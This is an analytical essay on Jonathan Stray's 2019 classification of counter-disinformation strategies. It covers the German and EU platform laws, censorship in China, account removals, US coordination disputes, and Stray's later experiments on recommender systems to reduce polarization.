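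Stray's account of Germany's 24-hour rule needs more correction. Under the Network Enforcement Act of 2017, the 24-hour limit ran from when a platform received a complaint and applied only to *manifestly* unlawful content. Platforms usually had seven days for less obvious cases. The act covered a list of existing crimes, which included defamation and threats as well as Nazi symbols and Holocaust denial. Fines of up to €50 million were for systematic failures in handling complaints, so a single late deletion would not normally have led to one. The act also did not make falsehood illegal, so a post claiming that salt stops radiation would have broken no law on the list.

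This design was a problem because platforms could be fined under the act for deleting too little but not for deleting too much. In January 2018, days after the act took full effect, Twitter blocked the account of the satirical magazine *Titanic* for a post that mocked a far-right politician by imitating her. Twitter was enforcing its own rules, so nobody can prove that the act was the reason, but critics had predicted this kind of mistake. The EU's Digital Services Act replaced most of the German law in 2024.

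### The Digital Services Act

The Digital Services Act (DSA) mainly regulates how platforms are run and leaves other laws to define illegal speech. Platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU must annually assess the risks their services create, including risks to elections and public health, and take reasonable measures against them. They must also submit to audits and give researchers access to data. The Commission can fine them up to 6% of worldwide annual turnover. A platform can leave a false but legal post online without breaking the DSA, but ignoring large numbers of fake accounts before an election may break it.

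In its first two years of full application, the Digital Services Act has produced little that bears directly on disinformation. The European Commission issued the first fine under the act, €120 million against X, on 5 December 2025, after an investigation of almost two years (Bellissens 2026, *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*). Pingen's *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision* (2026) describes breaches of transparency duties: the paid blue checkmark misled users about who was behind an account, and the advertisement archive was too opaque for researchers to use. In July 2026 the EU accepted X's plan to fix the problems (BSS 2026, *EU accepts X's plan to fix digital content violations*). The US government has announced that it will join Elon Musk's attempt to overturn the fine (Law360, *US Backs Elon Musk In €120M EU Digital Transparency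 Case*).

Chávarri (2026), in *La Comisión Europea multa con 550 millones a AliExpress*, reports that the European Commission imposed a larger fine, €550 million, on the shopping platform AliExpress for failing to police unsafe or illegal products, after an earlier decision against Temu.

Two cases against TikTok come closer to Stray's subject. After the first round of Romania's presidential election in November 2024, Romanian authorities reported massive disinformation campaigns and bots on the platform, and the constitutional court annulled the vote. The Commission opened an investigation, and almost two years later it was still asking TikTok for evidence, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026). On 6 November 2026, the Commission announced a preliminary finding about the way TikTok keeps recommending similar videos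 to the same person. Newsring's *TikTok riscă amendă de 6% din cifra de afaceri pentru practici periculoase* (2026) describes it as the first time the Commission has found that a social media platform's recommender system may break the act.

In the most recent case, on 3 December 2026, the Commission found, again provisionally, that Meta had failed to protect users from scam advertisements, some of which used AI-generated images of public figures. Its proposed remedies include verifying advertisers' identities and making suspect ads easier to report (European Commission's *Commission preliminarily finds Meta in breach of the Digital Services Act* (2026)). Fraud is one of the exceptions that Stray lists for American law too. Regulators may find it easier to begin with scams than with election rumours, because hardly anyone will defend a fake investment tip as political speech.

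American officials have called the DSA a censorship law, but its text gives that claim limited support because it sets no penalty for a false opinion. Still, a company facing a fine of 6% of turnover has a reason to delete doubtful posts, as companies had in Germany. Regulators must also judge whether a company's measures against risks to "civic discourse" are good enough. Whether the act leads to censorship in practice depends a lot on how the Commission decides the Romanian case.

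### Censorship

A deletion under the German act can be both censorship and the enforcement of a speech law, which Stray treats as separate categories. Parliament set the penalty, and company moderators deleted the post. The categories overlap because "speech law" describes where the authority comes from, while "censorship" describes what happens to the post.

If a platform deletes a post because a statute requires it, the person who wrote it can argue in court that the post was legal, but if the platform deletes it under its own rules, that person may have little recourse beyond the company's appeals process. Accountability is weakest when an official privately asks for a deletion and the company carries it out under its own rules, since each can say the other was responsible.

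Stray thinks censorship is difficult where the press is free and harder in a network, where people can copy and repost whatever is removed. China avoids the first problem by controlling the press. It reduces the second by making platforms responsible for what their users post, which leads companies to employ their own censors. It also punishes individuals, who since 2015 have faced up to seven years in prison for spreading false reports of disasters or epidemics.

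Even so, Chinese censors don't delete everything that annoys the government. In a 2013 study, King, Pan and Roberts collected millions of posts from nearly 1,400 Chinese websites before censors could reach them, then checked which ones disappeared. Criticism of the state and its leaders often survived. Posts that might bring people onto the streets were much more likely to be deleted, even when they supported the government. Stray made the same point in 2017, naming posts about organised protest as a main target. Censors who select posts by their potential to mobilise people are not really countering disinformation, since a true report of a protest is at least as dangerous to them as a false one. The targets have since widened. In September 2025 the country's internet regulator began a two-month campaign whose targets included excessive pessimism, such as claims that hard work is useless.

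The strongest argument against giving a state this power is the case of Li Wenliang, a doctor in Wuhan. On 3 January 2020, police reprimanded him for spreading false statements after he warned colleagues about a new SARS-like illness, later named COVID-19. Li was wrong to call it SARS but right that it was dangerous, and a rule against unconfirmed rumours had no exception for warnings that were partly right.

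### What removal achieves in a democracy

The best evidence comes from Twitter. After the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021, the company removed about 70,000 accounts that had spread misinformation. Stefan McCabe and colleagues, writing in *Nature* in 2024, tracked a panel of more than 500,000 active users before and after the removals. Misinformation necessarily fell among the removed users, but it also fell among people who had followed them. Many other spreaders of misinformation left Twitter voluntarily. Because the removals coincided with the attack and its aftermath, the researchers could not say how much of the fall each had caused.

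A mass removal can evidently shrink the audience for misinformation on one platform, but the people who left may still believe it and spread it elsewhere. The effect also lasts only as long as the policy. After Elon Musk bought Twitter in 2022, he restored many banned accounts.

Removal also depends on catching the material before others pick it up. *How deceptive online networks reached millions in the US 2020 elections* (Pan, Kim, Xu and colleagues, 2026) separately counts the people who saw a network's content from its own accounts and those who saw it through unaffiliated ones. Deleting the network stops its accounts from posting, but people who have copied the material can keep sharing it. During the pandemic, Facebook removed a good deal of antivaccine content, yet overall engagement with such content did not clearly fall, perhaps because committed users found what was left.

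Twitter made its decision about 70,000 accounts within days and without a court. Many people thought it was justified in an emergency, and a private company has the right to choose what it publishes, but that right also allowed Musk to reverse the decision.

### Who runs the show?

In his 2017 essay Stray argued that counter-propaganda needs good intelligence about who is behind a campaign, whom they work with and what they are posting now. He thought a loose network of journalists, universities and activists could spread messages well enough but could not provide this intelligence. "Someone needs to own the database and run the show," he wrote, and in an update he named the East StratCom Task Force as an example.

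By 2019 Stray was describing achieving a response that is "both distributed and coordinated" as perhaps the biggest challenge of all. He pointed out that no one can give orders to a free press, and that people in different parts of society may not even agree on what counts as disinformation. He had already raised the worry about agreement in 2017, so this is mostly a change of emphasis.

The United States had an office meant to coordinate at least the government's part. President Obama set up the Global Engagement Center in the State Department in 2016 to counter terrorist propaganda, and Congress soon expanded its mission to include disinformation from foreign states. It had about 120 staff and a budget of about $61 million. Its defenders point out that its mandate was foreign, and that it exposed operations such as African Initiative, a Russian outlet that spread false health stories in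 Africa.

Its critics objected to some of the organisations it funded, including the Global Disinformation Index, a British group that rated news sites for advertisers and gave several American conservative outlets poor marks. The State Department said that its grant paid only for work abroad. This reasonably answers the charge that the grant funded ratings of American outlets, but money for one project still helps to sustain an organisation's other work. The Daily Wire and The Federalist, two of the outlets affected, sued together with the state of Texas.

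Congress let the center's authority lapse in December 2024. In February 2025 the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's task force on foreign influence. In April Secretary of State Marco Rubio closed the smaller office that had taken over the center's work and accused it of silencing Americans. The federal government thus gave up much of the capacity for coordination that Stray had thought necessary, and did so partly because of the disagreement he had predicted.

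A parallel dispute concerned officials' contact with platforms. During the pandemic, the White House pressed Facebook and others to act against posts about vaccines, and federal agencies passed on reports of false claims about elections. Missouri, Louisiana and several social media users sued, arguing that a government's requests always put pressure on a company it can regulate. Zuckerberg gave this some support in August 2024, when he wrote that the Biden administration had repeatedly pressured Meta over COVID-19 posts, including humour and satire, and that the pressure was wrong.

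Defenders reply that officials also have a right to speak, that platforms often refused their requests, and that nobody else can warn a company about a foreign intelligence service's accounts. Zuckerberg himself wrote that the final decisions had been Meta's. In June 2024 the Supreme Court dismissed the case, *Murthy v. Missouri*, by six votes to three, because the plaintiffs had not shown that the government's actions, rather than the platforms' own policies, had caused their injuries. It did not decide whether officials had unlawfully pressured the platforms. A month earlier, in a case about the National Rifle Association, the justices had ruled unanimously that officials may try to persuade private companies but may not coerce them into punishing speech.

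Stray's 2017 phrase combines two jobs that a democracy can separate, owning the database and running the show. Owning the database means collecting evidence about who is running a campaign. Several bodies can do that and publish what they find, as Meta did when it released technical clues about a Russian network. Running the show means deciding what everyone else must do about the campaign. Both jobs can be political, as the Carnegie Endowment warns of any institution that declares what is false and backs its verdict with money or prestige. But readers and rivals can check a published database, and a platform can decline to act on it. They have no comparable defence against a private instruction from an official who also regulates the platform.

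## The paper's reception and Stray's later work on recommender systems

Few researchers have taken up Stray's six strategies. By April 2026, almost seven years after the workshop, Crossref, a registry of scholarly publications and citations, had recorded eight works citing the paper. The Social Science Research Council, an American nonprofit, lists the paper with Stray's abstract in an online collection of research on disinformation. Nobody appears to have published a sustained critique.

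Ruohonen cites the paper twice, only briefly, in the study of the Task Force's database. The paper appears first as a recent call for research on how institutions respond to propaganda, and then among works that question whether the Task Force has enough money and staff. Ruohonen doesn't use the six strategies, and draws on other authors when surveying possible countermeasures, which include media literacy and sustainable business models for journalism.

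Stray's 2017 essay on propaganda spread more widely than the 2019 paper. The blog Boing Boing covered the essay, and a Ukrainian government communications centre republished it. It gave practical advice to people who had to answer propaganda, which is probably why a government at war found it more useful than the later paper's classification. On his website, Stray lists the 2019 paper under "Everything Else", while three of the four projects he highlights concern recommender systems, the software that selects and orders the items each user sees.

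### Other ways to sort the defences

In a paper in the same 2019 proceedings, Christopher Walker, Sara-Jayne Terp, Pablo Breuer and Courtney Crooks borrowed their framework from computer security. Security teams describe a break-in as a series of stages and look for a way to stop it at each one. Terp and Breuer later helped develop the DISARM Framework, a public catalogue that groups countermeasures to disinformation by the stage of the campaign.

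Most of Stray's six strategies apply only once there is a false item to answer, demote or delete. In the invented salt panic, a security team would act earlier, when the wholesaler acquires several hundred fake accounts, and try to make accounts harder to create in bulk. None of the six strategies covers this. DISARM also lists better coordination between public and private organisations as a countermeasure, whereas Stray sees coordination as a difficulty for any response. Even when a democracy knows at what stage a countermeasure could work, it still needs Stray's question about legitimacy to decide whether to use it.

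A 2020 study for the United Nations Broadband Commission sorted responses to disinformation into eleven types, according to whether they target the disinformation itself, the people who produce and spread it, the means of spreading it, or the audience. It gave freedom of expression as much weight as Stray does and had separate categories for education and for cutting off advertising money.

The Carnegie Endowment's guide, which Bateman and Jackson (2024) wrote, examines ten interventions. Only half of them have a close equivalent in Stray's list.

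| Intervention in the Carnegie guide | Closest of Stray's strategies |
|---|---|
| Supporting local journalism | None |
| Media literacy education | None |
| Fact-checking | Refutation |
| Labelling social media content | Refutation |
| Counter-messaging | Alternative narrative |
| Cybersecurity for elections and campaigns | None |
| Statecraft, deterrence and disruption | None |
| Removing networks of inauthentic accounts | Exposure of inauthenticity, with censorship |
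| Reducing data collection and targeted advertising | None |
| Changing recommendation algorithms | Algorithmic filter manipulation |

The guide, for its part, has no case study on laws against false speech or on deleting individual false posts.

The gap more likely exists because Stray was sorting responses to particular messages than because he chose three institutions. A school that teaches children to check sources isn't responding to a particular message, and neither is a local newspaper that covers the council. The choice of institutions explains less because one of them, Facebook, was already working on media literacy, local journalism and advertising money. It barred fake news sites from its advertising network in 2016, showed users tips for spotting false stories in 2017, and in January 2019 pledged $300 million to news projects with an emphasis on local reporting.

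Where the two lists overlap, the guide mostly supports Stray but is more cautious. It finds that fact-checks can correct beliefs about specific claims without necessarily changing attitudes or behaviour, such as support for a politician who lied. It finds strong evidence that truthful campaigns that engage people's feelings work better than facts alone, which fits Stray's preference for alternative narratives. But the success of such campaigns is hard to predict. The guide's evidence on removing fake networks comes largely from what companies have chosen to disclose. It also notes that independent researchers had not directly tested whether changing recommendation algorithms would help.

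### What should a ranking system aim for?

Stray has spent much of his time since 2019 on that last question, perhaps because he thought a coordinated response in many countries would require "coming to terms with a deeply divided population," as he wrote in his summary of the 2019 paper.

Stray moved first to the Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include large technology companies, and later to the Center for Human-Compatible AI at the University of California, Berkeley. *What are you optimizing for?* (Stray, Vendrov and colleagues, 2021), first presented at a workshop in 2020, describes how companies had tried to improve their recommender systems, usually in three steps.

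Clickbait shows how the steps work. Early systems promoted whatever users were most likely to click, which rewarded misleading headlines. Engineers first *identified* the problem and defined clickbait. They then *operationalized* the definition by having people label examples and training software to recognise more of them. Finally they *adjusted* the system, which they could do by adding clickbait reduction to its training goals, favouring product changes that reduced clickbait, or ranking individual clickbait items lower when serving them.

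Demoting false stories, which Stray had called truly new in 2019, is an example of the third step. The 2021 paper discusses misinformation only briefly, alongside harassment and sexual content. Stray and his co-authors consider misinformation much harder than clickbait to detect automatically, because checking a video may mean finding and speaking to a witness.

Their main criticism of the three steps is that companies use them only after a problem is widespread, and then fix one problem at a time. For example, making time spent the goal instead of clicks may reduce clickbait but make the app more addictive. Companies are also more likely to notice problems that affect their engineers and the engineers' friends, and to solve them according to the engineers' morals.

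Stray and his co-authors look for alternatives in research on AI alignment, the problem of making an AI system act according to the values of the people it serves. They propose measuring users' well-being better, giving users more direct control, and asking for their considered judgments, for example by showing them a summary of their past month on a platform and asking if they are happy with it. They also want the people a system affects to help design it. In one project they cite, drivers, donors, recipients and staff of a food delivery charity each helped build a model of their own preferences, and the models then voted on how to allocate deliveries. The participants saw the result as fairer. It's less clear that this would work for political content, since everyone at the charity wanted food to reach people, while rival parties may want opposite things from a news feed.

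*Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (2022), which Stray wrote with experts in fields including law, psychology and political science, extends the argument. Engineers design most AI systems to maximise certain numbers, so whoever picks those numbers also picks the values the system serves. The paper lists values that matter for recommender systems, shows how social science methods could measure them, and describes designs that could promote them. A journal version followed in 2024.

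### Recommenders and political hostility

*Designing Recommender Systems to Depolarize* (Stray, 2021; final version published in the journal *First Monday*, May 2022) applies this approach to one social problem, polarization. Stray is most concerned with *affective polarization*, which is dislike and distrust of the other political side. He argues that social media could be a useful place to intervene, though he does not think it is the main cause of affective polarization at the national level.

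Stray explained the evidence on whether leaving Facebook reduces polarization in his interview with Hendrix (2021), *Can social media help depolarize divided nations?* Americans whom researchers asked to leave Facebook before the 2018 midterm elections became slightly less polarized. But in Bosnia and Herzegovina, people who stayed off Facebook during a week of genocide remembrance were more polarized than those who stayed on, because the people they knew offline were so alike. Closing Facebook would therefore not reliably reduce polarization.

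Stray's aim is *conflict transformation*, an idea from peacebuilding. Its supporters see conflict as a normal part of how societies change and try to make it less destructive rather than end it. A platform could do this through moderation (what it allows), ranking (who sees what) or the design of its buttons and menus. Showing people more posts from the other side can increase hostility, so Stray suggests also selecting for civility.

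Stray was not confident even about that, because nobody had tested such changes at scale. Above all, he wanted platforms to keep measuring polarization. He argued that they might eventually have to include these measurements in what their algorithms optimise, since an algorithm that rewards engagement can learn to stir up division.

Hendrix raised two objections, one of which was that this would be social engineering. Stray replied that liberty has to be balanced against other values, and that trying to influence people is not illegitimate in itself, because education and public health do it too. The comparison is limited, because schools and health campaigns usually state their aims openly and answer to elected governments, while users may never learn that a platform is trying to change how they feel about a party.

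The other objection is that polarization is the wrong thing to worry about when one side is attacking democracy or defending racial injustice. Stray accepted most of the premise, but answered that a society needs both peace and justice, and that neither side can remove the other from American politics. This is a good reason to want less hatred, but it doesn't show that a platform should treat all political anger as a fault, since people facing injustice may be right to be angry.

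Other researchers have used Stray's work on recommender systems more directly than they have used the 2019 paper. *Recommender Systems for Good (RS4Good)* (2024), a survey of the field, summarizes his advice to rank polarizing content lower and monitor the results. Aviv Ovadya and Luke Thorburn's *Bridging Systems* (2023) adopts conflict transformation as its aim and proposes rewarding content endorsed by people who usually disagree with each other. Community Notes uses the same principle.

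### The 2026 experiment

In March 2026 Stray, Baker and colleagues reported results from a large trial in *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*. They recruited American users of Facebook, Reddit and X who were willing to install a browser extension on their computers. When a participant opened a feed, the extension sent the first few dozen posts to the researchers' server, which could rearrange them before they appeared. The control group's posts also went through the server but came back in their original order, so any delay was the same for everyone.

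The researchers randomly assigned the final sample of 9,386 people to the control group or to one of five algorithms. The experiment ran from September 2024 to February 2025, through the presidential election. Three of the algorithms came from a competition with academic judges. The researchers chose the other two, which use software from Jigsaw, a Google unit that helped fund the study.

| Algorithm | Change to the feed | Change in the polarization index |
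|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Moves up posts and comments that show qualities such as compassion, curiosity and reasoning | Not statistically significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Does the same, and moves down insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 standard deviations |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaces the most political fifth of posts, favouring ones that defy stereotypes of each party | Not statistically significant |
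| Diverse Approval | Replaces political posts with ones that an AI model expects both Republicans and Democrats to value | Not statistically significant |
| Add News | Adds posts from 95 news outlets with high reliability ratings and a range of political leanings | −0.044 standard deviations |

The index combines how comfortable people would be with friends from each party and a "feeling thermometer", on which they rate each party's members from 0 (cold) to 100 (warm). Across all five algorithms, the index fell by 0.027 standard deviations, and the gap between people's ratings of their own side and the other narrowed by 1.5 points. Stray and colleagues note that this gap has grown by 0.6 points a year in the United States over four decades, so the change would undo about two and a half years of growth. Stray acknowledges in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization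 without Reducing Engagement* that the effect is still small. Part of it came from people feeling cooler toward their own party, which not everyone would count as progress.

Luck could account for some of the result. The researchers had registered ten primary outcomes in advance, and polarization passed the usual 5% threshold for significance. If the algorithms had no effect, ten independent tests would still produce at least one such result about 40% of the time. All five algorithms moved polarization in the same direction, but this is weaker evidence than five independent comparisons would be, because the researchers compared them all with the same control group. Earlier experiments offer more support for an effect. In one, changing feeds on X for ten days narrowed the gap by 2.1 points. In another, asking people to subscribe to news outlets from the other side narrowed it by about one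 point. Large studies with Meta around the 2020 election found no effect on polarization, but they tested different changes, such as chronological feeds and fewer reshared posts.

People's trust in others rose slightly. The researchers found no effect on support for political violence, empathy for the other side, well-being or knowledge of the news. Add News, whose designers mainly wanted to inform people, left them no better informed.

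The changes did not clearly hurt the platforms' business. Participants spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They also reported slightly worse experiences, especially with Add News and Challenging Stereotypes, perhaps because more political news is unpleasant or because the added posts came from accounts they hadn't chosen to follow. A gentler change may avoid worsening users' experience. In an eight-week experiment with 2,000 Bluesky users, researchers ranked toxic posts and posts from very frequent posters lower (Northwestern University, 2026). Users saw less toxic content and enjoyed the platform as much as before.

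The sample limits what anyone can conclude about the wider public. The researchers contacted more than 250,000 people to recruit participants, and only 3,739 completed the final survey. Of the participants, 62% were Democrats or leaned Democratic. The researchers found no sign that the algorithms affected who dropped out. The extension also could not change feeds on phones, where most people use social media.

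Stray and his co-authors expect a larger effect if a platform adopts such an algorithm for everyone, partly because politicians and journalists would then have a reason to write more constructively. That is plausible, but some would probably learn to write hostile posts that the software misclassifies as compassionate. Members of the team are now building GreenEarth, open-source software that will let users of Bluesky and related apps choose or create such feeds. As with optional demotion, letting users choose makes the change easier to defend, but the people who most need these feeds may not choose them.

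### From judging truth to reducing hostility

Stray does not connect this research with the 2019 paper. Neither *What are you optimizing for?* nor the 2026 experiment cites it, and he did not mention it in his interview with Hendrix. He did say there that he had been following his train of thought about polarization for "three or four years", which would take it back to 2017 or 2018. Any link between the two is therefore an interpretation, but there is a good case for one.

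In both the paper and his later work, Stray treats ranking as a power over what people notice, and asks who may use it. He ended his 2019 summary by writing that citizens "will require strong assurances" that methods against disinformation work and fit democratic values. In 2021 he told Hendrix that a few executives and engineers should not be making such choices. He suggested that whenever companies change a ranking system, they publish something like court proceedings that explain their aims, evidence and reasons.

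The target has changed, however. In 2019 an institution demoted an item because it was false. Most of the algorithms in the 2026 experiment respond to how people treat their opponents. Stray and colleagues give a practical reason for promoting good content over hiding bad content, which is that most users rarely see misleading material, so hiding it can help only a few of them. Yet moving constructive posts up had no significant effect on its own, while doing so and also moving hostile ones down did. (The difference between the two algorithms was itself too small to be sure of.)

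An algorithm that promotes kind posts can also promote false ones. In the salt panic, a worried aunt might write that she loves her family and begs them to buy iodised salt before it runs out. An algorithm that favours compassionate language could rank her post higher and a chemist's irritated correction lower.

Add News raises the question of truth again, because someone has to decide which outlets are reliable. The researchers used ratings from two companies, NewsGuard and Ad Fontes, so they didn't have to judge each post, but ratings of outlets are contested too. In November 2024, during the experiment, Brendan Carr, who would soon chair the US Federal Communications Commission, accused NewsGuard of taking part in censorship.
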